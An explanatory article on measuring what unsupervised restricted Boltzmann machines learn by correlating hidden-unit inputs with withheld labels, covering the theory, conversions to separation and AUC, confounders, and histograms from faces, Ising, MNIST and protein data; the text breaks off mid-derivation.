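# Correlating hidden-unit inputs with labels to find out what an unsupervised model has learned

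## Background: restricted Boltzmann machines, hidden-unit inputs and labels

Unsupervised learning fits a model to data without labels. For instance, a model of handwritten digits may be trained on thousands of images without labels for the digits they show. One way to check whether the trained model has still learned to distinguish the digits is to measure how strongly each quantity it computes from an image correlates with the digit shown. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2023), in *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, did this with restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. They correlated the input of every hidden unit with a property withheld during training.

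A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a probabilistic model with two layers of units. One layer holds a data point, the other holds a representation of it, and connections run only between the layers. The RBM descends from the Boltzmann machine, which Geoffrey Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and coworkers developed in 1983–85. The original machine was at first of little practical use because every training step required long simulations. The restricted version has fewer connections and trains much faster. In the 2000s Hinton's group used it to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time. According to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), networks pretrained this way learned to detect structures such as corners in images without labelled data, and labelling these structures afterwards was relatively simple. Other methods have since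 replaced RBMs for pretraining, and deep networks often outperform them. But Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi (2025), in *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, argue that RBMs remain very useful because researchers can inspect and interpret them more easily.

### Energy, input and state

In the simplest RBM every unit is either 0 or 1. For a black-and-white image there is one visible unit vᵢ per pixel. A weight wᵢⱼ, positive or negative, connects visible unit i to hidden unit hⱼ. Each unit also has a bias (gᵢ for a visible unit, θⱼ for a hidden one) that pushes it towards 1 or 0 whatever the other units do. The input to a hidden unit is the weighted sum of the visible units:

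Iⱼ(v) = Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ, or I = w·v for short.

Every joint configuration of the two layers has an energy,

E(v, h) = −Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ − Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ − Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)hⱼ,

and the energy fixes its probability,

P(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−E) over all configurations and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means high probability. The probability of an image by itself, P(v), is the sum of P(v, h) over all states of the hidden layer.

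For a given image, a hidden unit's input I is a fixed number, but the unit's state is random. The state is 1 with probability σ(θ + I), where θ is the unit's bias and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. In *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2010) calls θ + I the "total input". Including the bias doesn't change the input's correlation with a label, because it adds the same constant to every value.

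A machine with four visible units and one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let the weights be (2, 1, −1, −2), the visible biases 0 and the hidden bias −1. Picture A has only its two left pixels on, and picture B has only its two right pixels on.

| Picture | Input I | Energy if h = 0 | Energy if h = 1 | Probability that h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 0.88 |
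| B = (0, 0, 1, 1) | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0.02 |

Picture A with the unit on is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as picture A with the unit off, and 7.4/8.4 gives the 0.88 in the last column.

If the hidden bias is changed to −10 and the weights stay the same, the inputs are still 3 and −3 and still distinguish the pictures perfectly. But the unit turns on about once in a thousand draws for A and practically never for B. An input can therefore track a property closely even when the unit's state carries almost no information about it. Something similar happens in practice. When Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained an RBM on photographs of faces, some hidden units got stuck on or off, and the researchers checked for such units every five passes through the data and reset their weights.

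They worked with inputs rather than states for two reasons. First, the remedy they went on to propose acts on the weights, and a condition on inputs translates directly into a condition on weights. Second, the state depends on the image only through the input, so it cannot carry more information about a label than the input does. The state can, however, be uninformative even when the input is informative, as the unit with bias −10 shows.

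### Training and sampling

Training adjusts the weights and biases so as to raise the log-likelihood, which is the average of log P(v) over the data. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a single weight has a simple form:

⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩model.

Training measures how often pixel i and hidden unit j are on together, first when real images fill the visible layer and then in configurations that the RBM generates. Each training step changes the weight between them by a small multiple of the first frequency minus the second, and the weight settles when the two match. Biases follow the same rule, using how often the single unit is on.

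The four-pixel machine has only 32 configurations, so both averages can be computed exactly. Suppose the data consist of A and B in equal parts. Pixel 2 and the hidden unit are on together with frequency 0.44 in the data and 0.39 in the model, so the weight of pixel 2 rises from 1. For pixel 1 the frequencies are 0.44 and 0.46, so its weight falls slightly from 2. The two weights move closer together, as expected, since the left pixels always come on together in the data. The biases of the right pixels rise and those of the left pixels fall, which makes B more probable. The machine initially gives B about an eighth of the probability of A, although the two are equally common in the data.

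With hundreds of units, there are too many configurations to enumerate, so the model average has to be estimated by sampling. Gibbs sampling starts from any image, real or random. It draws the state of every hidden unit given the visible layer, then the state of every visible unit given the hidden layer, and repeats. Units within a layer have no connections to each other, so one can draw a whole layer at once. In the four-pixel machine, the pixels come on with probabilities 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12 if the hidden unit is on, and with probability 0.5 each if it is off. After enough rounds, the visible layer holds a sample from the RBM's distribution. A trained RBM generates new data in the same way. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues kept 100 of these sampling chains running throughout training and advanced them after each parameter update, which is called persistent contrastive divergence.

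None of these formulas uses labels. The data average is computed from only the images and the hidden states drawn from them, and the model average is computed without the images. However, the researchers did use labels to prepare some of the data. For their main digit experiment, they kept only the 0s and 1s from a larger collection, and in their protein data they gave equal total weight to sequences from bacteria and from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). Choices like these can make the contrast between two classes more prominent in the data.

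### Labels, and when they come in

A label is a known property of each data point, such as which digit an image shows or whether a face is smiling. After training an RBM without labels, researchers present the data points to it, record the inputs to the hidden units and compare these with the labels. The Paris laboratory behind the correlation method had already used this approach in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson, 2019). They trained an RBM on unannotated sequences of the WW domain, a short protein module that binds other proteins. When they plotted the inputs of two hidden units against each other, the sequences fell into three clusters that matched the standard classification of these modules by what they bind. A more recent protein study, *From Scarce Functional Labels to Label-Aware Generation in Homologous Protein Families* (2025),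 also uses labels only after training the RBM. It trains an RBM with 1,024 hidden units, describes each sequence by the probabilities that those units are on, and predicts the scarce labels from that description.

The property can be something other than a class of data points, such as a neuron's location. Van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues (2023), in *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics*, fitted RBMs to recordings of about 40,000 neurons in zebrafish larvae without giving the models the neurons' locations. They then found that the neurons tied to a given hidden unit were typically in only about three anatomical regions.

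Comparing hidden-unit inputs with labels shows what the model learned without supervision only if the labels were not used in training. Hinton describes an RBM with extra visible units that represent the class, which models images and labels jointly. A hidden unit in such a machine may correlate with the label simply because training fitted its weights to the label units.

Labels also differ in where they come from. For the protein sequences, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues looked up in a database whether each one belonged to a bacterium or a eukaryote. For the Ising model, a grid of small magnets or "spins" that each take the value +1 or −1, they computed the label from the data point itself, as the sign of the magnetization (the sum of all the spins). A label from outside may be only partly recoverable from the data, so a weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean the model failed,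 whereas a computed label is always fully recoverable. A hidden unit with equal weights on all spins also receives an input proportional to the magnetization, so a strong correlation with the magnetization's sign is less surprising than an equally strong one with a protein's bacterial or eukaryotic origin.

### Entangled and disentangled representations

An RBM may capture a label without having a single unit that corresponds to it. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) hypothesize in *Representation Learning* that the choice of representation matters so much to machine learning because representations differ in how much they "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data.

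In a model with two hidden units, each image can be plotted as a dot, with one unit's input on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. If the 0s form a round cloud on the left and the 1s form one at the same height on the right, the horizontal input alone separates the digits, and the representation is disentangled. If the clouds are then rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise about the middle of the graph, they stay equally far apart and a slanted line still divides them. But along either axis, their centres are about 30 percent closer than they were along the horizontal axis before the rotation, and the clouds overlap more. Separating the digits as well as before now requires adding the two inputs. The representation has become entangled, although the rotation has destroyed no information.

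The effect grows with the number of units. If the separation were spread evenly over 400 units, the distance between the centres along any one axis would be a twentieth of the full distance, and each unit alone would look almost unrelated to the digit.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the usual definition of a disentangled representation, in which each factor of variation is separately represented in just a few dimensions. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues adopt the core of this definition, though they acknowledge that its precise form is open to debate. Ordinary training does not guarantee such a representation. Kobayashi and Watanabe found, in *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines* (2025), that the hidden units of an RBM trained on Bach's scores mainly encode local patterns of timing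 and pitch rather than directly separable concepts such as melodies, chords or keys.

### The correlation as a diagnosis

The Pearson correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. To compute it for one hidden unit, we take each data point and multiply the input's deviation from its average by the label's deviation from its own, with labels coded as 0 or 1. We then average these products over the data and divide by the standard deviations of the input and the label. The result lies between −1 and 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Swapping which class is coded as 1 only flips the sign, so a histogram over hidden units can use absolute values. The correlation is meaningful only with many data points. In the four-pixel machine, with A coded as 1 and B as 0, ρ equals 1, but this value provides no evidence, because with two data points of different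 classes, any input that differs between them gives 1 or −1.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in June 2022 and the fourth in March 2023. They wanted to control generated data by setting one or a few hidden units, for example to produce the same face with and without glasses. Existing methods often relied on adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to recover the label from the representation while the first is trained to prevent it. Such training is hard to get right, and the paper instead proposes constraints on the weights of a single model. To show why these are needed, the researchers first trained ordinary RBMs on four datasets and plotted a histogram of the absolute correlations between hidden-unit inputs and labels for each. They concluded that standard training leaves label information scattered over many units. They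 did not treat the histograms alone as proof that the RBMs had captured the labels, but showed this by training simple classifiers that could predict the labels from the hidden-unit inputs.

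## Theory: what one unit's correlation with a label measures

Write u for the label, coded as 0 or 1, and angle brackets for an average over the data. The correlation between a hidden unit's input I and the label is

ρ = (⟨uI⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I⟩) / (σ_I σ_u),

where σ_I and σ_u are the standard deviations of the input and the label. The numerator is their covariance, which is positive when the input tends to be higher for data points with label 1. Since the input is a weighted sum of the visible units, one can rewrite the whole expression in terms of the unit's weights and the statistics of the data.

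### Weights and the class-difference vector

Putting Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ in place of I turns the numerator into

⟨uI⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I⟩ = Σᵢ wᵢ(⟨uvᵢ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vᵢ⟩) = Σᵢ wᵢqᵢ = w·q.

Here qᵢ is the covariance between the label and visible unit i, and the class-difference vector q has one such entry per visible unit. If a fraction p of the data has label 1, and m₁ and m₀ are the average data points with labels 1 and 0, then q = p(1−p)(m₁ − m₀). So q points from m₀ toward m₁. For images of the digits 0 and 1, q is proportional to the average image of a 1 minus the average image of a 0.

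The variance of the input is wᵀCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the data. Its diagonal holds the variance of each visible unit, and its other entries hold the covariances between pairs of them. This gives

ρ = w·q / (σ_u √(wᵀCw)).

A unit's correlation is high if its weights line up with the difference between the classes and its input varies little for other reasons.

The four-pixel machine from the background section illustrates this with a more varied set of pictures. Suppose half the pictures have label 1, and in these each pixel is on independently, with probability 0.8 if it is on the left and 0.2 if it is on the right. The other half have label 0, and the probabilities are swapped. Then q is 0.15 for each left pixel and −0.15 for each right pixel, and σ_u is 0.5. Five possible hidden units compare as follows.

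| Weights | w·q | Variance of the input | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.60 | 2.08 | 0.83 |
| (2, 1, −1, −2) | 0.90 | 4.84 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.30 | 2.28 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

The unit in the bottom row receives the number of pixels that are on, which has the same average in both classes. If we add a fifth pixel that is on in half the pictures of each class, and give it a weight of 4 in the unit (2, 1, −1, −2), w·q stays at 0.90, but the variance rises from 4.84 to 8.84 and ρ falls from 0.82 to 0.61.

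The data also limit how large ρ can be. It is highest when the weights are proportional to C⁻¹q, which favours pixels that differ between the classes and discounts variation the pixels share for other reasons. In the four-pixel data, C⁻¹q points in the same direction as q, so no unit's ρ can exceed 0.83, however well the model is trained.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues simulated the Ising model on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. Every spin has the same surroundings, so by symmetry all components of q are equal, and a unit has ρ = 0 exactly when its weights sum to zero. For example, a unit with positive weights on one patch of spins and equally large negative weights on another patch has no correlation with the sign of the magnetization. In the protein data, each of 62 positions has 21 visible units, one for each amino acid and one for a gap. Nearly all the sequences share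 a pair of glycines at one place, so the class averages there almost agree and q is close to zero. A hidden unit can have large weights at these positions that add almost nothing to its correlation with the label.

Apart from the label's frequency, q is the only part of the formula that requires labels. To find out how many it takes, the researchers drew small labelled subsets of the 0s and 1s, with equal numbers of each digit, and compared the q of each subset with the q of the full dataset. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if the directions agree. Averaged over 100 random subsets of each size, the cosine never dropped below about 0.6. With n labelled examples per class, it is roughly

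1 / √(1 + T/(nD²)),

where D is the distance between the class averages and T is the variance within the classes, summed over both classes and all visible units. In the four-pixel data T is 1.28 and D² is 1.44, so ten labelled pictures of each class give a cosine of about 0.96.

Like the bias, the scale of the weights cancels from ρ, because multiplying all the weights by a positive number scales w·q and √(wᵀCw) by the same factor. Dividing the weights (2, 1, −1, −2) by 1,000 therefore leaves ρ at 0.82. But with a hidden bias of −1, the unit now turns on with probability 0.27 for every picture. When it's on, it raises the probability that pixel 1 is on from 0.5 to only 0.5005, compared with 0.88 at the original weights. So a unit can have a high ρ and practically no effect on what the model generates.

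### From correlation to separation

A correlation of 0.3 or 0.7 is hard to picture. It helps to convert it into the distance between the two classes along the unit's input. Statisticians call the Pearson correlation with a 0/1 label the point-biserial correlation, and Luck (2020), in *Nonoverlap proportion and the representation of point-biserial variation*, relates it to this distance. Let s be the standard deviation of the input within each class, and let the class means lie d of these standard deviations apart. The covariance of input and label is p(1−p)ds. The total variance of the input is the variance within the classes plus the variance due to the gap between them, s² + p(1−p)d²s². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

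ρ = d√(p(1−p)) / √(1 + d²p(1−p)).

For the unit (2, 1, −1, −2), the class means of the input are 3.6 apart and s is 1.26. So d is 2.85, and the formula again gives 0.82.

From d one can estimate how well the input alone tells the classes apart. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, describe as a share of correctly ordered pairs. Take every pair made of one example from each class and count how often the example with label 1 has the higher input. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. (If ρ is negative, one counts how often it has the lower input.)

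Suppose the inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in both classes. The difference between two randomly drawn inputs, one from each class, is then also normal, with mean ds and standard deviation s√2. The probability that it is positive is

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the same proof, together with a version for unequal variances. The label's frequency does not appear in this formula, though it does appear in the formula for ρ. The last column of the table shows what happens to ρ if the classes stay equally far apart but only 5 percent of the data has label 1.

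| ρ, balanced classes | d | AUC of the single unit | ρ, label frequency 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 4.13 | 0.998 | 0.67 |

A unit with ρ = 0.1 is barely better than chance, although many such units together may predict the label well. A unit with ρ = 0.7 orders more than nine pairs in ten correctly.

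Austin and Steyerberg tested the conversion in simulations, including with inputs that were not normal. They found it very accurate up to an AUC of 0.8 or 0.9 when the variable was normal over the whole population, and least accurate for a log-normal variable, which has a long tail on one side. In real records of 9,298 heart-attack patients, ranking by age predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759, and the formula gave 0.760. In the simulations in *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026), however, estimates of d stayed accurate throughout, but the ranking probability calculated from d was substantially biased, particularly when the data were skewed or one group varied more than the other.

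Rare extreme inputs can make the conversion fail badly. For example, suppose a unit's input is normally 0 for one class and 1 for the other, but the unit also has weights of 100 and −100 on two pixels that each come on in 0.5 percent of the images, never together and regardless of class. These images raise the standard deviation within each class to 10, so d is 0.1 and ρ is only 0.05, yet the unit ranks 99 percent of pairs correctly. d can also rise while AUC falls, as *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) points out.

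The same work mentions a guarantee that requires no normality, only equal variances in the two classes. With a threshold midway between the class means, the error rate in each class is at most 1/(1 + (d/2)²), which simplifies to 1 − ρ² for balanced classes. A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 19 percent in each class. For a correlation of 0.7, the bound is 51 percent, which is no better than guessing. The high AUC that the table lists for 0.7 depends on the shape of the distributions.

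For some labels, even a unit whose input determines the label cannot reach ρ = 1. If the label is the sign of a normal variable and the unit's input is that variable, the correlation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, although the AUC is 1. In the Ising model, the magnetization of a large grid is close to normal when interactions between the spins are weak, so a unit with equal weights on all spins has ρ ≈ 0.8 with the sign of the magnetization, even though it determines that sign. When interactions are strong, the magnetization clusters around two opposite values, and the same unit's ρ is close to 1.

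### Rare labels and labels with more than two values

For a given d, ρ is largest when half the data has the label, and it can be much smaller when either class is rare. With d = 2, ρ is 0.71 if half the data has the label and 0.40 if 5 percent has it, because the gap between the classes accounts for 50 percent of the input's variance in the first case and 16 percent in the second. De Jonge, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2026), in *Can we include dichotomous variables in meta-analytic structural equation modeling?*, illustrate this with a disease. If patients and healthy people differ by half a standard deviation on some scale, the correlation is 0.07 when 2 percent of people are ill and 0.21 when 25 percent are. It would be 0.24 at 50 percent.

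Comparing raw correlations across labels can therefore mislead. If one unit has ρ = 0.4 with a label that applies to half the images, and another has ρ = 0.4 with a label that applies to 5 percent, their AUCs are 0.73 and 0.92, assuming normal inputs. A simple remedy is to compute d for each unit and convert it to the correlation the unit would have with balanced classes, d/√(d² + 4). Luck discusses this correction and finds that it matters when group sizes are unequal.

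Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues avoided the problem for the proteins by giving the two classes equal total weight. Their collection contained about 11,000 bacterial and 38,000 eukaryotic sequences. Without this weighting, weak correlations would have been about a sixth smaller for the same separation between the classes.

A label with more than two values requires one correlation per class. For the digits 0 to 3, the researchers define four labels, each equal to 1 for its own digit and 0 for the rest. Each label has its own class-difference vector. Correlating a unit's input with the digit's numerical value would make little sense, because digits that are close in value don't necessarily look alike.

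Every image belongs to exactly one class, so the four class-difference vectors sum to zero and a unit's correlations with the labels are linked. If the classes are equally common, the correlations also sum to zero. A unit with ρ = 0.6 for the 1s must then have correlations with the other digits that add up to −0.6, so a negative value for the 3s may mean only that the unit responds to 1s. Splitting the data into more classes also makes each label rarer, which lowers the correlation for a given difference in means. With ten equally common digits, a class whose mean lies two standard deviations from that of all the others gives ρ = 0.51, compared with 0.71 for two balanced classes.

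### Why inputs and not states

The researchers chose inputs over states because a condition on inputs is simpler to impose on the weights, and because a state cannot carry more information about the label than the input does. Setting ρ = 0 for an input means w·q = 0, a single linear equation in the weights. Setting the covariance between the state, σ(θ + w·v), and the label to zero gives an equation that is not linear in the weights and that changes with the bias.

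The limit on the state's information is a case of the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information (MI), the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits:

MI(label, state) ≤ MI(label, input).

This inequality does not extend to correlations, so a low correlation between a unit's input and the label does not by itself show that the unit's state is uncorrelated with the label. For example, a unit's input might be −4 or 4, equally often, for images with label 1 and always 0 for images with label 0. The average input is 0 in both classes, so ρ = 0. With a bias of −4, the unit practically never turns on at input −4, but it turns on with probability 0.02 at input 0 and 0.5 at input 4. It is therefore on for a quarter of the images with label 1 and only 2 percent of those with label 0. If the classes are balanced, the correlation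 between its state and the label is 0.34. The inequality still holds, because the input determines the label completely (1 bit), while the state gives only about 0.1 bit of information about the label.

### Information without correlation

An input can carry information about a label yet have zero correlation with it, because ρ depends only on the class means. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* contains an example in which this happens for every possible unit. Each data point is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and its label is 0 if the vector's length is at most 1 and 1 otherwise. Reversing the sign of every component doesn't change the length, so each data point has an equally probable opposite in the same class. Both class means are therefore zero, so q is zero and ρ is 0 whatever the weights.

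A two-dimensional example shows what the inputs still reveal. About 39 percent of the points lie inside the circle of radius 1. For any weight vector of length 1, a unit's input is the point's position along that vector's direction. If the input is above 1 or below −1, which happens for 32 percent of the points, the point must lie outside the circle. If the input is close to 0, the probability that the point lies inside rises from 39 to 68 percent. This information disappears only if all the weights are set to zero, which leaves a model in which the visible units are independent. The researchers use the example to argue that requiring zero mutual information can be too strict for an RBM.

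Correlating the label with the square of the input can detect this kind of relation. In the two-dimensional example, that correlation is 0.44. More generally, the covariance between the label and the product of two units' inputs picks up differences in how the inputs vary and vary together within each class. No finite list of such measures covers every possible relation.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues prove that zero correlation does rule out information about the label when the data are normally distributed and the probability of label 1 depends on a single weighted sum of the visible units, through the same σ curve that governs a hidden unit. They show that the direction of q makes w·q = 0 equivalent to zero correlation between this sum and the hidden unit's input. The two are jointly normal, so zero correlation makes them independent. The input of a unit with ρ = 0 therefore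 carries no information about the label. Black-and-white images are not normally distributed, so the theorem is at best a rough guide for them.

### Correlation through a third property

A unit may correlate with a label because both are related to something else. The class-difference vector contains every difference between the class averages, whatever its origin. In the RBM study, bacterial sequences of the protein have more gaps than eukaryotic ones, partly because the two groups differ in length. A hidden unit that responds only to gaps will therefore correlate with the bacterial label.

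CelebA, the face dataset used in the study, has many such links. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) reports correlations between 39 of its attributes over all 202,599 images. Heavy makeup and lipstick correlate at 0.80, and smiling forms a group with high cheekbones. *From Seeds to Semantics* (2026) also finds a strong association between smiling and high cheekbones in 170,000 generated faces. If a hidden unit has a correlation of 0.6 with the makeup label and no other relation to lipstick, it will still have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48 with the lipstick label.

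If the third property z has labels of its own, one can allow for it with a partial correlation. The idea is to predict both the input and the label from z by a straight line and then correlate what the predictions leave over. For a single third property this comes to

ρ(I,u | z) = (ρ_Iu − ρ_Iz ρ_uz) / √((1 − ρ_Iz²)(1 − ρ_uz²)).

Suppose an input has ρ = 0.5 with the label, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with a third property z. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.51, so the partial correlation is about 0.02. Almost all of the original 0.5 was due to z. The drop is often smaller. In Park and He's figures, makeup and lipstick correlate at −0.67 and −0.79 with the attribute "Male", and controlling for "Male" lowers the correlation between makeup and lipstick from 0.80 to 0.60.

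Partial correlation, like ρ, captures only linear relations, so it removes only the linear part of the relation to z. For a yes-or-no property, a more direct check is to compute ρ separately for images with the property and images without it. Both methods require labels for the property.

It is also not always right to control for the third property. Smiling lifts the cheeks, which probably explains part of the association between smiling and high cheekbones. A unit that responds to raised cheeks may be detecting part of a smile, and controlling for cheekbones would then discard that part. For the proteins, whether to control for gaps depends on the question. Gaps are legitimate evidence of whether the RBM has learned anything that distinguishes bacterial from eukaryotic sequences, but one has to control for them to find out whether it has learned differences in the amino acids themselves.

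## Observation: the correlations found in four datasets, and what to compare them with

*Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* contains a histogram of absolute correlations for each of four datasets: photographs of faces, simulated magnets, handwritten digits and protein sequences. Each dataset has its own label, and some labels show much more strongly in the raw data than others. This affects the histograms regardless of what the RBMs have learned.

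### The four datasets

CelebA is a public collection of 202,599 colour photographs of celebrities, each labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The histogram uses the label for whether the person is smiling. Since the RBM's visible units can only be 0 or 1, the researchers converted the photographs to greyscale and then to black and white, comparing each pixel with a threshold that depends on the brightness and contrast of its surroundings. They then shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels.

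The paper is inconsistent about the size of the RBM for faces. The passage that introduces the histograms gives 200 to 400 hidden units for all four datasets, but the section on faces and the table of architectures give 5,000 for CelebA.

In the Ising model, each spin on the square grid interacts with its four nearest neighbours. The energy E is −Σvᵢvⱼ, summed over neighbouring pairs, so it is lower when neighbours agree. The probability of a configuration is proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. At small β, the spins point almost independently and nearly cancel out. Above a critical β of about 0.44, most spins agree, and the grid as a whole points either up or down. The researchers simulated up to a million grids of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 spins, at values of β from 0.35 to 0.5, and used the sign of the magnetization as the label. For these data they gave the RBM ±1 hidden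 units and no biases, because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels. The researchers kept only the 0s and 1s, about a fifth of the collection, and used the digit as the label. They made each pixel black or white depending on whether its intensity exceeded half the maximum.

The K Homology (KH) domain is a module found in proteins that bind DNA or RNA. It folds into three helices and three sheets, with a cleft that holds four letters of a single strand of DNA or RNA. One mutation in a human KH domain causes fragile X syndrome, an inherited intellectual disability. The dataset contains the roughly 11,000 bacterial and 38,000 eukaryotic sequences mentioned earlier, aligned so that corresponding positions match. Each sequence is labeled as bacterial or eukaryotic. Related species often have nearly identical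 sequences. To keep large families of near-copies from dominating, the researchers divided each sequence's weight by the number of sequences that differ from it at fewer than 20 percent of positions.

| Dataset | Label | Visible units | Hidden units (table of architectures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | smiling or not | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 5,000 |
| Ising model | sign of the magnetization | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 400 |
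| MNIST 0/1 | digit 0 or 1 | 28 × 28 = 784 | 400 |
| KH domain | bacterial or eukaryotic | 62 × 21 = 1,302 | 400 |

### The shape of the histograms

For the proteins, the hidden units have low correlations with the label. For the Ising model and the digits, some units have higher correlations, which form a tail on the right of the histogram. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues describe these patterns without giving counts or cut-offs, and they do not say which group the faces belong to.

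Every tail lies on the right because the histograms show absolute values. Signed correlations could have tails on both sides. Dropping the sign loses little, because the sign is arbitrary in an RBM. If a hidden unit has states 0 and 1, we can reverse the sign of its weights and bias and add its old weights to the visible biases without changing the probability of any image. The unit is then on whenever it would have been off, and its input and ρ both change sign. In the Ising machine, which has no biases, reversing the weights alone has the same effect.

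How prominent a tail looks also depends on the number of units. Ten strongly correlated units make up 2.5 percent of the histogram in a machine with 400 hidden units, but only 0.2 percent in one with 5,000. They may then be too few to see, although they carry just as much information about the label. If the CelebA histogram covers 5,000 units, the lack of a visible tail would not rule out a few units that respond strongly to smiles.

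For the Ising model, the supplement shows the three units at the far end of the tail, taken from an RBM trained on 64 × 64 grids at β = 0.443, just above the critical value. The researchers plot each unit's weights as an image over the grid, with a histogram of its inputs underneath, coloured by the sign of the magnetization.

Since q has the same value at every spin in this dataset, the most correlated units are those whose weights have the largest sum relative to the variation in their input. Such a unit doesn't have to cover the whole grid. If the magnetization is ±0.7 per spin, any one spin agrees with the majority 85 percent of the time, and its correlation with the label is 0.7. A unit with equal weights on a small patch of spins does at least as well. Trained RBMs learn localized weights when the interactions are strong, according to the paper. So a unit in the tail may respond to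 the state of one patch, which agrees with the rest of the grid because the whole grid is magnetized. This would fit the finding that fixing the state of the most correlated unit did not flip the magnetization of the generated grids.

The paper doesn't explain why the histograms differ, but the differences between the classes suggest reasons. In a magnetized Ising grid, every spin differs between the classes. Most 0s are rings with an empty centre and most 1s are strokes through the centre, so a unit that responds to a piece of stroke on the ring or in the centre will tend to favour one digit.

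Bacterial and eukaryotic KH domains differ at only some positions, and mostly in how often a given amino acid or gap occurs there. Bacterial sequences more often have gaps around positions 35 to 40 and a lysine at position 19, while eukaryotic ones more consistently have a glycine at position 49. The rest of the variation occurs within both groups, and a unit that captures this variation will have a low ρ. Most units trained on faces probably have low correlations too, because a smile changes the mouth and cheeks, while hair, pose and background vary for other reasons.

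All these reasons concern the data, and none requires the RBM to have learned anything about the label. To find out whether training contributed to the correlations, we need to know what the histogram would look like without it.

### Sampling noise

Even a unit that has nothing to do with the label will rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a finite sample. With n independent labelled examples, its ρ varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The largest |ρ| among many such units is several times bigger. For 400 unrelated units it is typically 3.1 standard deviations from zero, which gives

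- 0.03 with 10,000 labelled examples,
- 0.10 with 1,000,
- 0.31 with 100.

A tail that reaches 0.3 would therefore be no evidence that the model had learned a label if the correlations were computed from only 100 labelled examples. Testing more labels also raises the largest correlation expected by chance. With 5,000 hidden units and all 40 CelebA attributes there are 200,000 correlations, and the largest would reach about 0.44 by chance with 100 labelled faces, but only 0.01 with all 202,599.

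Noise is thus negligible for the faces and about 0.03 for the 0s and 1s. It is harder to estimate for the proteins, because sequences from related species share features by descent and the weighting only partly corrects for this. If the 49,000 sequences were independent, the largest of 400 chance correlations would be about 0.014. But if they carried only as much information as 1,000 independent sequences, chance correlations could reach 0.1, which is not negligible in a histogram of low values.

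There are two simple checks. One is to use half of the labels to pick the most correlated units, then recompute those units' correlations using the other half. The other is to shuffle the labels among the data points many times and compute the histogram each time. Shuffling keeps the inputs and the frequency of the label the same but breaks the link between inputs and labels.

Passing the shuffling test shows that the input and the label are related in the data, but not that training created the relation. *PhysSAE* (2026) makes this point about networks trained to solve the equations of physics. These networks take a position and a time, and the concepts under study, like most physical quantities, vary smoothly over both. Shuffling a concept's values over the grid of positions and times destroys this smoothness, so every smooth concept passed the test easily. A network with random weights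 also computes many smooth functions of position and time, so it can correlate with such concepts without training.

### Untrained weights

The same problem arises for RBMs. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues drew the initial weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1/√N, where N is the number of visible units. These weights contain no information about the data, but the hidden-unit inputs they produce can still correlate with a label. The formula for ρ in the theory section gives the strength of this correlation.

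Let the weights of a unit be independent, with mean 0 and variance s². Then w·q is a sum of independent terms with mean 0 and total variance s²|q|², so

w·q = s|q|z,

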